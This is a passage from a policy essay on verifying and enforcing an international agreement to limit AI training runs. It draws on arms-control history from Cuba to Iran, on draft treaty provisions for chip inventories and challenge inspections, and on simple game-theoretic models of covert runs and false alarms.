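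They answer that inspections reveal more than compliance and may help a rival, a problem Daley also expects with AI. No agreement is possible if one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear for his safety, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

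Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so limits on air power would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its military stores were and made France doubt its promise of help.

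Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic than Gan about agreements where inspections would reveal nothing except compliance. They argue that such a deal would always be possible, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, a cheater would get no bigger a head start than it would have had without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

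Their conclusion assumes that inspections cost very little compared with arming or war. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring is what ends the agreement. If it were close to zero, the two countries could afford more monitoring as the window shrank, and the pause could last much longer. The disagreement largely disappears if the main drawback of monitoring is that it reveals secrets, a drawback Gan leaves out of the model.

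By this reasoning, AI would be partly easy and partly hard to limit. A large data centre is like a battleship, because it takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Its chips are more like the interwar aircraft factories, since they can serve customers one day and train a prohibited model the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma for states that want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. Dismantling the world's AI chips would involve a similar trade-off.

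Some states have found ways around the problem. Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count missile silos without entering each other's territory, which made the first strategic arms agreement possible in 1972. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did require inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators instead designed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing its technical details.

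According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make an arms agreement between adversaries possible.

An AI counterpart to the missile sensor may be feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could, with serious effort, verify rules for data centres within a few years. In one scheme, special-purpose hardware in the data centres would send evidence to a separate facility that both sides had checked, and the facility would analyse it without exposing the underlying data. This scheme would make it safer to open a declared data centre to inspectors. But a state looking for a hidden data centre would still want the kind of unlimited access that both superpowers refused.

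## What states did when they tried to finish weapons in secret

The closest parallels to a covert training run are weapons that governments built or deployed in secret. They give some idea of how far such a project gets before others notice, and whether fear of discovery makes a government hurry.

### The missiles in Cuba

In May 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 150 kilometres from Florida. The plan called for 36 medium-range missiles, which could reach Washington, and 24 intermediate-range missiles, which could reach most of the United States. Khrushchev meant to keep the deployment secret until after the American congressional elections in November, then visit Havana, sign a defence treaty with Fidel Castro in public, and reveal that the missiles were already in place.

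Castro wanted to announce the missile agreement at once, since Cuba was entitled to accept the weapons. Khrushchev refused, probably because an announcement would have given President Kennedy time to stop the ships. In 1962, Time magazine described a similar theory, which held that Khrushchev hoped to present a fait accompli while the elections distracted the Americans, and that he would feel free to take Berlin if Kennedy let it pass.

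The deployment broke no treaty, and the United States had also put nuclear missiles in Turkey, under an agreement for fifteen Jupiters that Chang and Kornbluh (1998) date to October 1959. But the deployment contradicted Moscow's assurances. In September the Soviet ambassador told the president's brother that there would be no offensive missiles in Cuba, and Khrushchev told the American ambassador much the same on 16 October, the day Kennedy learned of the missiles.

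Kennedy had tried to deter Khrushchev by publicly warning on 4 September that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise "the gravest issues", but the first missiles were already at sea. Using Soviet records, the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev responded by adding short-range nuclear weapons to the deployment.

American intelligence nearly missed all this. In an official estimate of 19 September, analysts judged that Moscow would probably not take such a risk, and officials kept U-2 spy planes away from the interior of Cuba for about five weeks because they feared losing one.

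| Date in 1962 | Progress of the deployment | American response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 September | The first medium-range missiles reach Cuba | Kennedy's warning is four days old |
| 14 October | Crews are building the launch sites | A U-2 photographs them |
| 16 October | Work continues | Kennedy hears of the photographs and calls his advisers together |
| 22 October | Some medium-range missiles are probably ready | Kennedy reveals the discovery and announces a naval blockade |
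| 24 October | Ships with the intermediate-range missiles have turned back | The blockade takes effect |
| 28 October | All 24 medium-range launchers are ready, by the CIA's estimate | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal |

The Americans put their response into effect 46 days after the first missiles arrived. They took 36 days to detect the missiles, one to identify them in the photographs, seven to decide on a response and two to carry it out. The medium-range force was not ready until a few days later, and the intermediate-range missiles never arrived.

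Because Khrushchev didn't know the Americans had found the sites, Kennedy and his advisers could argue in private for six days. Several of them first favoured an air strike, but the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. A blockade suited a partly complete deployment because it stopped the missiles still at sea. It also left Moscow to decide whether to fire the first shot.

The blockade could not affect the missiles already in Cuba, so Kennedy had to use compellence for those. He threatened further action and offered a bargain. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* recounts that Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a guarantee that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

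Early discovery probably made it easier for Khrushchev to retreat. He had not yet announced the missiles, so he faced no celebrating crowds as Argentina's junta did after it seized the Falklands. If he had already stood beside Castro in Havana and pledged to defend Cuba with the missiles, removing them would have done him much more political damage. Two days after backing down, he explained himself to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný in a conversation that Cold War International History Project (2024) lists among its most revealing documents.

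Exposure made the Soviet crews hurry. On 26 October the White House reported that they were still building the sites rapidly, apparently to have them all working as soon as possible. Once the sites had been discovered, working faster no longer risked giving them away, and missiles that could fire would be more dangerous to attack.

The Americans had also discovered only part of the deployment, so an invasion would have met nuclear weapons that its planners did not know about. Photo analysts spotted launchers for short-range Luna missiles on 25 October, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, American policymakers learned only in 1992 that the nuclear warheads for them had been in Cuba too. The Soviet forces also had dozens of nuclear cruise missiles and moved some of them close to the American base at Guantánamo, according to the Archive's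 summary of Michael Dobbs's research.

Castro was furious at the settlement and refused to admit inspectors. *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* (Zubok) covers the talks that the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan held with him and his colleagues from 3 to 12 November. The Americans confirmed the withdrawal by photographing missiles on the decks of departing ships. The Soviet Union also removed, on its own initiative, warheads that the Americans had never heard of and so couldn't check for.

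### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. During the 1980s it built a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. International inspectors missed the programme because they visited only the sites Iraq declared.

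Within weeks of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ordered a crash programme to make a single bomb by about April 1991. Its scientists were to extract highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union. Inspectors checked that fuel roughly twice a year and found it all in place in November 1990, so the scientists could have expected several months before the next visit.

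An American-led coalition started bombing in January 1991 and wrecked the laboratories. The scientists would probably have missed their deadline anyway, because they had not finished designing the bomb. The coalition did not know it had stopped a crash programme, which outsiders learned of only in 1995, when Kamel defected.

Iraq is probably the clearest case of a state rushing to build a nuclear bomb after promising not to. Saddam's government was reacting to the danger of war over Kuwait, not to being caught, as nobody had discovered the plan. The coalition needed more than five months to assemble its forces, and a bomb finished in that time might have made it reconsider attacking.

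North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. By 1992 inspectors had found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, so other governments had strong evidence of a violation fourteen years before its first nuclear test. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. In a review of the book *Seeking the Bomb*, Shaw (2022) notes that North Korea also pursued a uranium route to a bomb while the freeze was in force, and that the United States was late in meeting its commitments.

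The freeze broke down in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and soon said it had extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The program sped up only once North Korea was running it more or less openly.

Other states had nearly four years to act between North Korea's withdrawal and its test. They had detected the violation and knew who was responsible, but they never agreed on a response strong enough to stop it. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China didn't want its neighbour to collapse. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons.

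### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so their nuclear tests in May 1998 didn't violate it, but both faced sanctions under American law if they tested. In December 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations at India's desert test site, and pressure from Washington helped persuade the Indian government to stop. In 1998 Indian engineers worked largely at night and put their equipment back in place before satellites passed overhead. India's tests on 11 May surprised the CIA. Pakistan tested on 28 May.

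The risk of discovery gave India a reason to hide its nuclear weapons work better. According to South Asian Voices' *Article Review*, the political scientist Gaurav Kampani found that India had nuclear weapons by 1989 or 1990 but no reliable way to deliver them until possibly 1996. Kampani blames internal secrecy for much of the delay. A government that keeps a project from its own officials and armed forces can't easily draw on their help.

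The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests. It eased many of them within months and dropped most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 it opened civilian nuclear trade with India. Both countries ignored a Security Council resolution calling on them to stop developing nuclear weapons, and other governments gradually came to tolerate their arsenals.

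### A violation that nobody announced

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians while expanding its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

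In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it couldn't prove one, and the weapons programme continued. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then they raised the matter privately at first, while relations with Mikhail Gorbachev were improving. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

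Soviet leaders never used these weapons to confront anyone. The weapons could have been useful in a war, but announcing them would have proved the breach and encouraged others to prepare vaccines or rearm. The violation was therefore complete for years without becoming a fait accompli, because an opponent can't accept or reverse a gain it doesn't know about. A government that plans to stay silent also has less reason to rush, because it has no unveiling to prepare for.

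### Iran before the strikes

Iran, a member of the NPT, says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile*, 2025). In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 Western leaders revealed a second one, under a mountain at Fordow.

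Negotiators then tried to control how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The 2015 deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typically used in bombs, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. These limits were meant to keep the time needed at about a year, longer than inspectors and governments would take to notice an attempt to build a bomb and respond.

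The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. A year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits, announcing most of the steps it took, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, so going from 60% to 90% takes comparatively little time.

Estimates of Iran's distance from a weapon can be confusing because some cover only the uranium and others the whole bomb. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, made the estimate for uranium in early 2025. Those for a whole bomb are from Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which reports what unnamed sources said about American intelligence:

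| When | What Iran would be making | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 2015 deal | Uranium for one bomb | Two to three months |
| Under the deal | Uranium for one bomb | About a year |
| Early 2025 | Uranium for one bomb | Probably less than a week |
| Before June 2025 | A whole bomb | Three to six months |
| After the strikes of June 2025 | A whole bomb | Nine months to a year |
| May 2026 | A whole bomb | Nine months to a year |

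By early 2025 Iran could probably have produced the uranium for a bomb faster than other governments could agree on a response, but American intelligence judged that it wasn't building one. Iran may have wanted the bargaining power of being close to a bomb, or feared that trying to finish one would bring an attack. IAEA inspectors were at its sites almost daily, so it had little hope of making that attempt unnoticed.

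### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran anyway on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, starting a twelve-day war that the United States later joined. Their strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. But 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, remained unaccounted for. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but has been unable to check.

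Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the war. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites under an agreement reached in Cairo in September, but later that month European governments used a provision of the 2015 deal to bring back United Nations sanctions, which freeze Iranian assets abroad and stop arms deals. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that they did so because Iran had not opened direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation or accounted for the uranium. Iran responded by abandoning the Cairo agreement, so the immediate effect of the sanctions was to reduce inspections.

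At the start of 2026, American and Israeli intelligence agencies had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or taken concrete steps towards a warhead, according to TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times. The agencies believed that much of the uranium was buried under rubble.

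The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February, and their strikes killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The campaign mostly targeted conventional forces. A truce followed on 7 April, and the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb was unchanged. Ynet's sources suggested that delaying Iran much further might require destroying or removing its uranium.

Iran's intentions may have changed since then. In July American intelligence assessed that the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted a warhead for a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). But the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged plants since June 2025, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès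 à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. That doesn't rule out work at an undeclared site.

Diplomacy has achieved little. RT's *Trump's Iran gamble now enters its hardest phase* described detailed nuclear talks in Switzerland in June, after the two sides signed a memorandum in Islamabad. But by November, negotiations to limit Iran's nuclear work had never properly started, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

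In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The agency said in its report of 13 November that it can't rule out a diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It has lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium and about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Inspectors have recently seen only one of the sites Iran has declared, the Bushehr power plant. Washington has offered a $20 million reward for information about the programme, which suggests that it now depends heavily on informants.

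Iran says inspections would help its enemies. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested on 15 November that the IAEA probably wanted to see the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. He refused access until the war was permanently over. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency couldn't demand inspections while declining to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would help the CIA had a similar effect. Iran may also have something to hide, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

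New construction adds to the uncertainty. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, described a fortified complex being built unusually fast inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Work began in December 2025, and the institute thinks the complex may be for missiles but can't rule out a nuclear purpose, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The newspaper also reports that the IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan.

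By the end of November 2026, more than seventeen months after the first strikes, there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb, although American analysts thought it would need nine months to a year. Iran may not have tried, or the buried uranium may have delayed it. The strikes roughly doubled or tripled the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, but they also ended the inspections that might have revealed such a decision.

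Some Iranian officials now regret their earlier restraint. Ali Shamkhani, defence minister in the late 1990s, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*. Another government in Iran's position might conclude that stopping just short of a weapon is the most dangerous choice.

### How often hiding works

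In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2017) compares how every state known to have pursued nuclear weapons went about it, whereas most earlier researchers studied why states pursue them. He identifies four strategies. Sprinters build openly and as fast as they can, while hiders work in secret. States in sheltered pursuit rely on a great power that tolerates their program. Hedgers develop some of the technology but put off building a weapon.

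At least 29 states have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear*. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of Narang's later book, adds that ten states tried in secret. Put together, the figures look like this:

| Strategy | States that tried to build a bomb | States that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
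| Sprinting | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding | 10 | 1 |

The sprinters were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had shelter. South Africa, the only successful hider, built its bombs in the 1980s, before it joined the NPT. It dismantled them before telling the world in 1993, so it never presented anyone with a fait accompli.

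The success rate for hiding depends on how Narang classifies the cases. North Korea concealed much of its work, and IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), a profile of Narang, treats its programme as a secret one that succeeded. Israel and Pakistan also concealed a good deal. If all three counted as hiders, four of thirteen would have succeeded instead of one of ten. The sprinters all succeeded partly because Narang reserves that category for states too powerful for others to stop.

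Narang's theory predicts how a state will pursue nuclear weapons from its security threats, allies, domestic politics and vulnerability to attack, and MIT News reports that it is right in more than 85% of historical cases. Switzer considers it a useful rule of thumb rather than a testable model, partly because its first variable is whether a state faces a serious threat, which is usually why the state wanted a bomb. Shaw objects that Narang leaves out the many states that never seriously considered nuclear weapons.

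In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Narang argues that fear of preventive action drives many decisions by hiders, the states that pursue nuclear weapons in secret. They hope to reveal a finished weapon before anyone can stop them, but they put secrecy ahead of speed. Concealment makes a programme less efficient, as he said in a 2017 interview, and gives others more time to find it.

Syria got closer than most states that tried. When Israeli jets bombed its secret reactor in 2007, Narang estimates that Syria was within weeks of finishing. He can only mean finishing the reactor, since Syria would still have needed much longer to produce plutonium and make a bomb. Narang also says that leaders often expect to lose the programme if they are caught but to stay in power, as Bashar al-Assad did for another seventeen years. Leaders may therefore see the penalty for being caught before they finish as tolerable.

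### Sanctions before and after the start

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller examines why sanctions against nuclear programmes seem to fail so often. He draws on data from countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, they have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way.

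Miller explains the difference as a selection effect. States that depend heavily on American trade or protection have the most to lose, so they tend not to start. Those that start anyway are mostly isolated governments that sanctions can't hurt much. Counting only the sanctions America imposed therefore makes the policy look less effective than it is, because it leaves out the programmes that the threat of sanctions prevented. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, the political scientist Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on sanctions convincing and well supported.

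A threat might also fail after work begins because the risk of getting caught shrinks as completion approaches, as in the earlier calculation for A's training run. Miller's result fits that idea but doesn't test it, since selection alone could produce the same pattern. Miller's result does suggest that a government should settle and announce penalties before anyone starts.

Civilian industry can also make a state easier to restrain. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Their reactors attract monitoring, and their governments have more to lose from sanctions. An AI industry that relied on foreign chips and customers might give other states similar leverage.

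### How much governments hurried

These cases suggest that not every state close to a weapon feels a strong urge to finish it. About a third of the states in Narang's count never went beyond hedging, and many hiders worked for years without success. Sweden and Switzerland gave up largely because they couldn't agree at home on whether they wanted the bomb. India left a working capability half-developed, and Iran spent years close to producing weapons-grade uranium.

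Governments hurried mainly when secrecy had lost its value or an attack seemed near. Soviet crews in Cuba sped up after Kennedy's speech, and North Korea did so after it expelled the inspectors. Iraq tried to hurry while its plan was still secret, but it expected a war. Governments that still hoped to keep their work secret usually accepted delay. This agrees with the earlier calculation of when a faster run is worthwhile.

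Enriching uranium and building reactors is difficult, however, and some programmes would surely have gone faster if their engineers had known how. It isn't always possible to tell from the historical record whether a government chose to wait or couldn't go any faster.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most nuclear hiders were small or medium-sized powers that feared attack by a stronger one. The states best able to train a prohibited AI model are the United States and China, which look much more like Narang's sprinters. Nobody stopped any of the six sprinters, but none of them was breaking a treaty against building the bomb, and most had less to gain from hiding.

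A new nuclear programme usually needs years to produce its material, whereas a state with enough chips might finish a prohibited training run in weeks. The closest nuclear parallel to a state with large declared data centres is Iran in early 2025, which could have turned its declared uranium stockpile into weapons-grade uranium within days, despite having promised not to make any. It is mildly encouraging that Iran did not do so, but it would still have had to build a bomb from the uranium, while a finished model is ready to use.

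If Iran gave up its 440.9 kilograms of uranium, inspectors could weigh them, just as American pilots could count the missiles leaving Cuba. Nobody could check the surrender of a model's weights that way, because the state could keep a copy, so the kind of exchange that ended the Cuban crisis would be much harder to arrange.

A small nuclear arsenal can protect its owner for decades, even against a rival with thousands of warheads, but the advantage an AI model gives may fade much sooner, so its owner has more reason to use it early. If the model can also speed up AI research, finishing a month sooner may matter far more than it would with a bomb. For both reasons, the slow pace of past nuclear proliferators could be a poor guide to how AI violators would behave.

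The Soviet biological weapons programme is in some ways the best match for secret development of prohibited AI, although it produced weapons and not a general-purpose tool. The Soviet Union broke a treaty it had helped to create, using laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. It hid the true scale of the work for about fourteen years, until one of its scientists defected.

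## Stopping a violation before it is finished

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for so long partly because the treaty it broke had no routine inspections, deadlines or agreed penalties. An AI agreement could include all three, which would help the other parties act while a training run is unfinished and the data centre can still be shut down.

### Making preparation a violation

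If an agreement bans only large training runs, B has no violation to object to until a run starts, and with 500,000 chips A could finish a very large one in a month. Secretly collecting that many chips would probably take A years. An agreement that also bans undeclared chips lets B object at any point in those years. It also makes attribution easier, because undeclared chips are a violation whether they are training a prohibited model or forecasting the weather.

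*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how detailed such rules might be. Parties would have 120 days to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. They would give inspectors a list of the chips and their locations, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a party couldn't explain missing chips by claiming it had thrown them away.

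The treaty would also let inspectors review training runs before they begin. Governments would report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with its code, and inspectors could order a pause if the model looked dangerous. If a developer exceeded the limits without permission, the parties would presume it was trying to build superintelligence. B could then show a violation without proving what A intended.

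Rules like these will produce many violations that don't matter. Even a careful inventory will miss some chips, and most of those probably won't be in a secret data centre. If B treated every discrepancy as a breakout, the agreement wouldn't last long, so the first response to an early warning has to be mild.

A state might also prepare to race by leaving the agreement. Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice. MIRI wants a departing state to spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters. A government that wanted to race would be unlikely to cooperate, but its refusal would warn the other states while they could still act.

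### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection is a visit that one party demands to a site it suspects, whether or not the owner has declared it. Scher and colleagues modelled theirs on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Their articles on inspections and disputes set deadlines for the accused party, but not for the council that runs the agreement:

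| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| The accused party acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
| The accused party explains itself | 5 days |
| The council approves a challenge inspection | None |
| The accused party opens the site | 24 hours after the council's call |
| The council rules on the violation | None |
| The council chooses a response | None |

If B waits for an explanation before requesting an inspection, it could lose six days plus however long the council talks. That might be tolerable if A's run takes 29 days, but a three-day run would be over before B made the request.

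The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would approve inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. *If Anyone Builds It* instead proposes a council of 15 members that decides by majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections even harder to block, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop them. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments may not use a fast procedure even when they have one.

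A day's notice gives A plenty of time to send a finished model elsewhere, since transferring a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. Removing 100,000 chips in a day would be much harder, especially because the draft lets foreign officials watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A challenge inspection is therefore most useful before A has a model worth copying.

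The draft also limits each party to receiving 20 challenge inspections a year. Cheating becomes safe once the inspections run out, as in von Stengel's model. With 20 inspections, this is probably a minor problem unless B wastes many of them on false leads.

### Protecting people who report violations

Employees may know about a secret project long before foreign inspectors do. Scher and colleagues' draft would protect employees who report one, along with their families. It would cancel secrecy contracts that silence whistleblowers, set up confidential reporting channels, and require governments to offer asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from their own governments.

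Suppose 200 people know about A's project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to 98%. For a team of 50, the same change raises the chance of a report from about 40% to 64%. Protection might therefore make the most difference with small teams, which other methods are worst at finding.

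Real employees don't decide independently whether to report a violation, and a government can screen them for loyalty, stop them travelling or threaten their relatives. Hussein Kamel, whose defection exposed Iraq's crash programme, returned home in 1996 after Saddam Hussein promised to pardon him, and was killed within days. The draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation, but that would do little to deter a government already hiding a prohibited run.

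Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers. They worry that governments would see the payments as bribes to betray their countries, which might make the agreement harder to negotiate. Rewards could also attract people with invented stories, so inspectors would still need to check the reports.

### What happens after the council finds a violation

When the council finds a violation, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let it demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. But the draft doesn't match particular responses to particular breaches or require the council to use any of them. A government that expects little more than angry speeches, as in Iklé's argument, might still be right.

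Protective Actions include sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. Any party could take them if it had "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to. The party would have to keep its action necessary and proportionate, explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat was over. It couldn't use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

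This lets the state that wants to attack decide for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the council's review may come only after the damage is done. Under the draft, the state should try sanctions and the Security Council first unless time is short, which it is in almost any AI breakout. The draft also bases these actions on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. Since the Charter refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", many governments would probably dispute that a training run qualifies.

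Most treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues defend stating it explicitly because they think clear threats deter better and a written rule can also set limits. They hope the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before they act, but this seems optimistic because the ruling itself has no deadline.

The 2015 Iran deal is a better model for a response agreed in advance. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. European governments invoked this rule in 2025, and it worked as designed. For AI, the waiting period would have to be much shorter, since 30 days would be enough to finish the month-long run in the earlier example.

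The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the opposite problem: it specifies the most drastic response but not the milder ones. Each government could destroy the other's newest chips, but would expect to lose its own in return. A critic objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying chips, and doubts that either country would sign on those terms. In the scenario, the two presidents shout and threaten each other on the phone over a new training method until Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

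One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and was happy with its choice. The author argued that even without more structure, openness about research and each side's threat to the other's chips would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but a government that has no options between making a telephone call and wrecking both economies will probably hesitate for a long time.

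### Why acting early is dangerous

Scher and colleagues list the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which aimed to weaken its ability to make weapons of mass destruction, as one precedent for Protective Actions. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The last of its biological programme was gone by 1996.

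Debs and Monteiro's model helps explain why a government might attack a rival that isn't arming. In the model, states can hide their investment in weapons, so suspicion alone can provoke an attack. A government that could have missed a secret programme can't treat a lack of evidence as reassurance.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a finished secret weapon raises A's payoff by 8 and lowers B's by 10. Running the programme lowers A's payoff by 1, and a preventive attack lowers A's by 4 and B's by 2. B attacks if it finds proof of a programme, and it has a 50% chance of finding proof if A has one.

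B's decision is difficult when it finds nothing. If B never attacked without proof, A could expect to gain 1 by cheating. If A always cheated, B would do better to attack even without proof. As in the inspection game, neither side should be predictable. In equilibrium, A cheats a third of the time, and B attacks half the times it finds nothing. Four out of five of those attacks hit A when it has no programme.

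Making attacks easier reduces cheating, but a larger share of the attacks are mistakes. If an attack lowered B's payoff by only 1, A would cheat 18% of the time, but nine in ten attacks without proof would hit an innocent country. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that aren't arming. An agreement that relied on easy sabotage could have the same effect.

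If better monitoring raises B's chance of finding proof above about 58% in this example, A expects to lose by cheating, and B no longer has a reason to attack without evidence. Monitoring therefore protects B from a secret programme and also protects A from a mistaken attack, which gives an honest government a reason to accept inspectors.

### When most alarms are false

The simplified model assumes that proof is never wrong, but real monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose that 2% of years contain a covert run, and that monitoring catches 80% of those runs but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, the results would be:

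| | Years with a covert run | Years without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 16 | 49 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are correct. The monitoring is fairly accurate, but covert runs are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones.

A government might still attack on these odds. If an attack were certain to stop a real run, it would be worthwhile whenever a finished model would do more than about four times as much harm as the attack. A government that shared MIRI's fear of human extinction would judge the harm to be well above that threshold. The governments most worried about superintelligence could therefore be the most likely to attack an innocent rival.

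B might instead start its own run. MIRI expects states to try sabotage if they learn that a rival is racing to build superintelligence. But it warns that states with their own chips may join the race if they aren't sure they can stop the rival. A false alarm could therefore start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

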